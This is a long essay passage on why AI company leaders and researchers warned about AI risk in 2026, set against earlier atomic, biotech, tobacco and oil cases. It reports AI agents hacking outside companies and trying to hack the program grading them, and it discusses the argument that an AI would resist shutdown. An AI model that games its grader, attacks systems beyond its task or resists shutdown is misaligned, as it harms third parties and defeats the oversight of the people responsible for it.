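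The employees' petition on pacing AI development, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July. The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked only for the ability to slow down. More than 1,300 people signed, including senior researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a race towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, was risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

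Jacob Coxon resigned two days later, before any of his shares in Anthropic vested. He had worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and so directly on making AI more capable. Of his two employers, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. According to Stanciuc, he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and he thought that private companies should not decide alone to develop such systems. He urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions". White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, quotes his forecast that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control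 already".

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed within a day, but reports of his wording differ. In an angry response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". So Hubinger attributes the belief that extinction is possible to his colleagues as well as himself, but he gives the estimate as his own, and only as a lower bound.

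The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omits the words "greater than" from Hubinger's estimate. The article's summary also adds a condition, a lack of proper safeguards, that is not in the sentences Newport quotes. Unlike other accounts, Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. His forecast is about systems that nobody has built yet.

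Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. If he is right about seniority, the concern doesn't come mainly from junior staff. But he gave no figures, and he works on safety, so he may know the worried executives better than the others.

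Hubinger's number is hard to compare with other published estimates because they cover different outcomes and time periods. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction. Nolan compares Hubinger with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey questions had no ten-year deadline, and a 10 percent chance within a decade is much more alarming than the same chance at any time.

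Newport thinks this kind of talk hides what the danger is. He attributes the summer's break-ins to a narrow type of system, AI agents that had hacking tools, few restrictions on their actions, and days to run unsupervised. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. His proposal would deal with the incidents that had already happened, but it would not satisfy Hubinger, who fears that future models will be dangerous because of how capable they are.

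### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A general slowdown hurts the leading company less than the companies behind it.

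His first reason for changing his mind was AI's growing role in building its successors. He wrote that this was the main cause of drastically faster progress since about the summer, and that if it continued unchecked, it could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason was the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His mention of Anthropic suggests that he was not just trying to discredit a competitor.

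His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
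2. **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, knowing how hard it would be to verify.

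Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators but did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei hoped that a coordinated slowdown would give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, without any company losing its commercial position or America losing its lead.

Three of his main competitors answered within days. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though he thought parts of the plan needed more work. Altman went furthest, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, Altman also called the Hugging Face attack a "wake-up call". He said the public was right to fear both losing control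 of AI and having a few powerful companies impose their views on the world. His own company was responsible for the attack and is one of the powerful companies he meant. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed outside testing but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster.

President Trump rejected the push for a slowdown. On September 14 he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the danger a "hoax". The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) describes him as blaming the push on politics or a Chinese scheme. The Chinese government didn't want a slowdown either. White reported that its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the American companies of "fearmongering".

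Trump's refusal was more about the pace of AI than its safety. On September 29 he and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers among its terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The executives who had agreed with Amodei two weeks earlier got the outside checks he wanted, but no limit on speed.

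### A draft for a law

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel. He now wanted Congress to act, and proposed five principles for a law on *frontier* models, meaning the most capable ones of their time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, spells them out:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the dangers whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and it discloses serious incidents.
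2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outside testers examine the models and can block both a release and further training inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary arrangement from September becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** When a company has trained a significantly more capable model, it waits before using that model to improve the next one.
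5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting a federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could pass stricter rules in most areas. The proposal is far more specific than the sentence he signed in 2023. Its second and fifth principles would allow officials to stop Anthropic's own work.

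Amodei also announced that Anthropic would observe its own 14-day waiting period and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap is equally consistent with thinking that slowing down is right but damaging to do alone, and with wanting credit for caution while giving up little.

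Amodei still rejects a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could do so safely. He also objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what builders and governments do.

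Amodei and Hubinger disagree less than it seems, because Hubinger's number may reflect his guess about how well people will choose. They still leave a listener with different impressions, since Amodei presents the danger as something a careful company can make very small, while Hubinger says that his careful company does not yet know how to do that.

### The builders who reject the alarm

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that they are wrong. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is developing systems that learn how the physical world works. He considers this a better route to intelligence than language models. His commercial interest therefore matches his scientific opinion, as Amodei's does.

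LeCun mainly argues that the machines people fear are not close to being built. Language models learn mostly from text, and he thinks they lack the understanding of the physical world, the lasting memory and the ability to plan that real intelligence requires. In 2024 he wrote that before worrying about how to control systems much smarter than humans, people would need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat. That remark is less convincing now, because by the summer of 2026 agents built on language models were breaking into companies' computers. LeCun could reply that skill with code is not general intelligence, but a system may not need general intelligence to do great damage.

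LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that humans and other social animals got that drive from evolution, and that AI did not evolve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that year that a machine needs no such drive to be dangerous. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that engineers would build in other goals to prevent this and would correct mistakes as they went, as they have with aircraft. The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. The agents that Amodei describes sacrificed themselves, so they had no strong instinct to survive, but they attacked strangers in pursuit of a task. The real disagreement between LeCun and Amodei is over whether engineers can correct such behaviour as quickly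 as companies make the agents more capable.

LeCun replied to Amodei's September essay by criticizing his track record. According to Slashdot, he posted that Amodei was already claiming in 2019 that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, was too dangerous to publish in full. He added, "Everyone should make fun of them now." OpenAI held back the full version for nine months, mainly because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution looks excessive in hindsight, but it concerned a different danger, and one false alarm is weak evidence about the Hugging Face attack, which actually happened.

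Andrew Ng co-founded Google's first large deep learning team, Google Brain, and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He now teaches AI online and runs a fund that starts AI companies. Many such companies depend on *open models*, which anyone can download and adapt, and he fears that strict rules would put an end to these models. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open models. Hinton replied that his own case did not fit this theory, since he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

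Ng had reasons besides suspicion. In December 2023 he described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war. He then told the model to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans caused most of them. Over many attempts with different wording, it never called the function and instead proposed options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. This was a fair answer to the old worry that a machine would follow an instruction to an absurd and deadly conclusion. But Ng tested a chatbot in short exchanges, and the agents of 2026 misbehaved during long, difficult tasks.

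He also thinks that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. In 2024 he used this argument against a California bill that would have made developers responsible for catastrophic harm from their largest models. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes no sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The comparison works well for misuse by customers, but less well for a model that attacks somebody when no customer asked it to.

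Huang has the most obvious financial interest of the three, because almost every leading AI company buys Nvidia's chips, and slower AI development would mean fewer orders. The day after Trump's call, he told another conference, "Run as fast as you can." He acknowledged Coxon's courage but thought the panic had created a false choice between moving fast and being safe. He argued that new regulations were unnecessary because a company that doubts whether a product is safe can wait to release it.

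That advice assumes the danger begins when a company releases a model. The summer's incidents happened during internal tests of unreleased models, so delaying their release would not have prevented the incidents. This is why Amodei's proposals cover training and internal use. Huang's position is still coherent for someone who thinks such incidents are ordinary engineering faults, which companies have a strong incentive to fix because customers will not buy a product they can't trust.

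Some builders reject warnings of extinction but don't think AI is safe. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in 2020. According to Slashdot, she thinks the companies stoke fears of extinction to avoid discussing harms that are already happening, such as autonomous weapons. She is as hostile to the industry as Coxon is, and she agrees with Huang that the warnings are misleading but on almost nothing else.

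### How the builders divide

The positions of five company leaders on the main public appeals show how much their support depended on what they were asked to support.

| Leader | Six-month pause, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Agreed; promised embedded evaluators |
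| Amodei (Anthropic) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Wrote it |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Agreed with the direction |
| Musk (xAI) | Signed | Not among the first signers | Did not sign | Agreed |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Opposed it |

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the appeal that made no specific demands, but did not sign those that would have stopped their work. In 2026 they supported slowing down, provided their competitors did too. Musk signed the pause letter when he had no model of his own. The pioneers were more consistent. Bengio signed all three of the earlier appeals, and Hinton signed the two that appeared after he left Google.

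Expertise does not explain the split, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for the same body of work. We also cannot tell from the signatures how most builders feel. The 1,300 employees who signed the July statement are a small part of the industry's workforce, and those who did not sign may be unworried, busy or afraid for their jobs. The 2022 survey suggests that modest concern was common among researchers well before the recent alarms, though worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it.

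AI's builders are divided, and the panic models fit some of them. Huang defends his product and says the market will take care of safety, much as a panic theorist would expect of a manufacturer. But the theorist would not expect so many other builders to warn about AI, including the heads of rival companies that agree on little else.

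## Earlier scientists who warned about their own work

Scientists were warning the public about their own dangerous work long before AI. Physicists who had helped make the atomic bomb did so in 1945, and molecular biologists did so in 1974. In 2024, a group of biologists, including some who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria, did the same. The panic models didn't account for these people either, so the gap predates AI. But nearly all of these earlier warners were salaried scientists with no product to sell.

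### The atomic scientists

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

That June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. It argued that secrecy could not protect America for long, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and that a bigger stockpile could not protect it either, because an enemy with fewer bombs would be tempted to strike first. That left an international agreement, which would require trust, and they thought a surprise attack would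 destroy it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Inspectors could later ration uranium ore or track every pound mined.

Franck's group knew it would seem strange for people who had started work on the bomb to object to using it. They answered that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason to build it so quickly. A military censor inked out the next sentence.

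In July, Leo Szilard, one of Franck's group, and 69 colleagues made a narrower request in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The signers ranged from senior physicists to a laboratory technician, and they took some risk by signing. Officials later drew up lists that classed them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

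Neither group asked for the work to stop, and other scientists on the project disagreed with them. A Science Panel that advised the government and included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

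Franck's group predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in August 1949. The group also wrote that the world was on a path that "must lead to total mutual destruction" unless nations agreed to stop. An arms race followed, but it has not led to that destruction so far.

After Hiroshima, the scientists could campaign openly for international control of atomic energy, along the lines of a plan that American officials drew up in 1946. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) describes how they and their allies deliberately used fear to win support. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, began a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself." A radio programme described an atomic attack on Chicago after which troops closed the city and nobody buried the dead. The office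 manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one of its speakers to "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background."

Boyer writes that the scientists acted "from the highest motives", believing that international control was the only alternative to human extinction and that this justified any means of rousing the public. So people who are sincerely afraid can still run a calculated campaign of fear. The scientists also had interests of their own, and in Washington they lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic research and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Congress created a civilian commission instead, though Boyer thinks this gave only the appearance of civilian control.

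The campaign for international control failed. In January 1950 Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and most of the public supported him. Boyer holds the scientists partly responsible. They had taught Americans how terrible the bomb was without convincing them that diplomacy was the solution, and many concluded they would be safest with more bombs than anyone else. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report and helped lead the campaign, wrote in 1951 that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

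The campaign's effect is hard to judge because the Soviet bomb gave Americans good reason to be afraid regardless of what physicists said. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) points instead to disagreements among the scientists and their failure to support the campaign fully. Boyer first published his argument in 1986 as a caution to antinuclear activists, whose scare tactics he distrusted even though he had joined their movement.

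### The biologists who stopped

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described her next experiment to a class on animal viruses. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and contacted Berg. Berg was indignant but could not be certain the work was safe, so he postponed it.

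Mertz's plan involved *recombinant DNA*, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, made the technique much easier. Other researchers began asking for the materials, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

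The following July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to join its eleven signers in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signers included Cohen, Herbert Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

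The biologists did stop some of their experiments, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as universally observed. No AI laboratory paused after the open letter of 2023. The biologists' halt was easier to keep because it covered only some experiments, lasted about seven months, and did not change most participants' salaries.

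The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended at a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the press, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The scientists struggled to agree until the last night, when lawyers warned them that they might be personally liable for an accident. The next morning a large majority voted to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued rules that ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on the way out.

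Concern then spread to the public. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, imposed its own three-month halt on the research, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate it. Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm opposed the response. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied against a strict bill in New York, and the governor vetoed it, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Berg told Congress that the proposed controls would stifle creativity. Watson called the halt he had supported "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Congress passed none of the bills. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

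This history has led some scholars to suspect that the scientists mainly wanted to regulate themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's approach can protect scientists' independence in the short run but has ended up creating distrust. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and weapons. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not.

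Scientists' wish to regulate themselves explains the lobbying of 1977 better than it explains the original warning. When Berg put off the tumour-virus experiment in 1971, there was no public controversy to calm or bill to block. Mertz, who had the most to gain from the experiment, gave up recombinant DNA work altogether, although she had the materials to become the first person to clone a gene. By 1974, however, scientists worried that they would lose control of their research if the public stopped trusting them, so Berg and his colleagues could have feared both the bacteria and Congress.

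In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Yi found that Stanford officials discussed how this looked while the university's own scientists were advising everyone else to "go slow". Cohen told a lawyer that he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow safety rules. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The company chose to make human insulin from artificial genes, partly because the NIH rules did not cover them.

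### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*, which no one had made. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Our proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and our DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in reverse. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made from reversed molecules.

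Living things recognise each other largely by shape, so immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The group thought that making one would take at least a decade, and asked that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They wanted funders to refuse such projects but supported continued work on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs.

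Several of the authors gave up work they had wanted to do. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. But she and her colleagues had university posts and other projects, and nobody was close to selling a mirror bacterium. They could also expect attention, and perhaps funding from foundations concerned with catastrophic risks. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, objected that a ban now would be like banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

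The warning has met little resistance so far. A UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium in 2025, and nobody has announced making a mirror cell. Campaigners also took up the warning. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, noted that even some researchers in the field wanted a ban, much as Senator Sanders cites the people who build AI. We can't yet tell whether the warning was right, and we may never find out if everyone follows it.

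### The companies that denied harm

The "Frank Statement", a newspaper advertisement that tobacco companies ran in January 1954, shows how differently a maker with sales to protect can behave. In December 1953, scientists reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice had caused cancer. Within days, the heads of the largest companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, and they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

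In the advertisement, the companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, called their customers' health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research. But a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, which had signed the advertisement, had already surveyed the evidence that year and told the company that it tended to confirm the link. The companies continued to express doubt publicly for decades. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public.

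The tobacco companies did not object to all fear of cigarettes. Lorillard, another signer, had advertised its Kent brand since 1952 as offering unusual health protection because of its filter, which then contained asbestos. Thierer's account of technopanics allows for this, since the advertising seemed to place the danger in other companies' cigarettes.

The oil industry denied climate change despite warnings from its own scientists. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's executives that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for humanity to change the climate. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. Yet in 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

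### Sales and silence

The warners and the deniers differed in how they earned their living, and also in the kind of harm they faced.

| Who spoke | Income from selling the product | When the harm would come | Whom it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | No | Mostly in a future war | Everyone |
| DNA scientists, 1974–75 | No, though a patent application was coming | Soon, if at all | Laboratory workers first, then anyone |
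| Mirror-life scientists, 2024 | No | At least a decade away | Everyone |
| Tobacco companies, 1954 | Yes | Already happening | Mainly customers |
| Oil companies, 1990s | Yes | Mostly in the future | Everyone |
| AI company leaders, 2023–26 | Yes | Mostly in the future | Everyone |

Future harm is easier to admit than present harm, because nobody has died yet and nobody is to blame. Harm to everyone may also be easier to admit than harm to customers, who can stop buying. But the oil companies denied a danger that was mostly in the future and would affect everyone. At Exxon, Black, who was paid to do research, warned his superiors, while Raymond, who answered to shareholders, cast doubt in public.

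These cases suggest that having sales to protect matters more than the kind of harm. But they are a few famous cases, and they leave out the many scientists who kept quiet despite having nothing to sell. The biologists' later behaviour also supports this, but less clearly. Cohen opposed laws on recombinant DNA while Stanford pursued his patent, but Berg, who had reservations about patenting academic work, opposed them too.

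Most AI builders have a counterpart among these earlier scientists. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, likens its signers to the atomic scientists. The comparison fits pioneers such as Hinton and Bengio. Staff who sign petitions and keep working resemble the scientists in Chicago. Coxon resembles Rotblat, except that Rotblat left quietly.

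The comparison does not fit Altman or Amodei, who sell the product, as the tobacco and oil executives did, but also warn about it, as the scientists did. They justify building AI with a version of the atomic scientists' reason for building the bomb, which is that someone worse might get there first. That reason no longer applied to the bomb once Germany was beaten, and Franck's group no longer thought the bomb's original purpose justified using it. An AI company can keep giving the reason because it can nearly always point to another competitor.

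The closest precedents are businesspeople who admitted a danger, but each differs from the AI builders in an important way. Herbert Boyer signed a warning as a professor before he started Genentech, and the company did not go on to warn that its own work might cause a catastrophe. Jacek Olczak, chief executive of the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, said in 2021 that Britain should ban cigarettes within a decade, while his company was still selling them. But by then the harm was beyond dispute, and the company had a replacement to sell, a device that heats tobacco without burning it.

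Executives rarely warn about their own products because a warning usually drives away customers and gives injured people evidence to use in court. A tobacco executive who admitted in 1954 that cigarettes caused cancer would have risked both. An AI executive who warns of human extinction takes less of a risk because he is mostly describing models that do not exist yet. Customers can keep using the current models, and nobody can sue him for a catastrophe that has not happened.

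## People who feared AI before they built it

AI executives may risk little by warning about AI, but that doesn't explain why they would want to. One possible reason is that several of them feared AI before they helped build it.

The selection account begins with a belief that was rare until about ten years ago, that machines might match human intelligence within a few decades and then far exceed it. In 2008, when Shane Legg finished a doctorate on the theory of superintelligent machines, most AI researchers left the subject to science fiction. Only people who took the idea seriously had reason to fear such machines or try to build them, and they had reason to do both, because a technology that powerful could cure diseases, make its owners rich or kill everyone. Some also concluded that someone would build it anyway and that they themselves would be more careful than most. A company founded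 by such people would have been full of worried staff the day it opened, before anyone there had seen a machine do anything alarming or needed to sell one.

### Where the fear came from

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had helped break German codes during World War II, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would then design a better one, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

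Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, changed his mind in a similar way but much faster. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that superintelligence would be deadly unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and he has argued this ever since.

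The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could be dangerous without hating people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book dense, but it became a best-seller.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, outsiders with a cause and little money, were the kind of people a panic theorist would expect to raise an alarm. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the budgets of their two institutes at about $1 million a year each in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). But some of their readers later started AI companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things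 a person can. He added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent most of those years warning people not to build AGI until they knew how to make it safe.

### Legg and DeepMind

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a post from August 2009 in which he criticised Yudkowsky's institute for betting everything on a single design that it could prove safe. He proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. It would study safety in the background, and when one team began to succeed, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

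In an online exchange, Legg summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter. Anyone who believes this has a reason to work at the front of the field, or close to whoever is there.

That Halloween he told an audience of 50 in London that by the early 2020s he expected many groups to be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get access to the largest supercomputers, and nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the result safe. Wood (2009), who was there, called this a nightmare in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The forecast has held up rather well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Hubinger said in 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

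*Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Legg's best-known remark, that AI is "the number one risk for this century". In the same interview, he put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". But according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he gave that interview in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, so the posts and the talk of 2009 are better evidence of what he thought before then. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made the sale conditional on Google setting up an ethics board for AI.

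### Amodei in 2013

On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and three other people to argue about the institute's strategy. The others were Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who later joined Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

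In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites this meeting as evidence that the company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The transcript doesn't support this claim about Amodei. He took the subject seriously, but he mostly said that Yudkowsky had overstated the danger.

Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and then it covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei thought this would be "a very strangely written AI", since a system that understood people well enough to make them smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do.

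Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make some basic mistake about how the world works and fail before they could threaten anyone. He expected people to be able to read an AI's plans and switch it off if they didn't like them. When Yudkowsky described an AI that predicts disaster if anyone shuts it down, Amodei answered that people should shut it down anyway. He said the dispute was mainly about how hard it would be to see what an AI was thinking, and whether researchers would bother to try. According to the MIRI summary, which all five participants approved, Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

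So Amodei's interest came before his alarm. In 2014 he went to work under Andrew Ng at Baidu, who has never shared the fear, and in 2016 he moved to OpenAI. The next year, in a podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he said he worked mainly on safety, in a team of two, and hoped that AI companies could learn to cooperate as more of them joined the field. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "How do we win?" Amodei was already building AI by then, though at a non-profit with almost nothing to sell, so selection can't account for all of his fear.

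### Musk, Altman and the start of OpenAI

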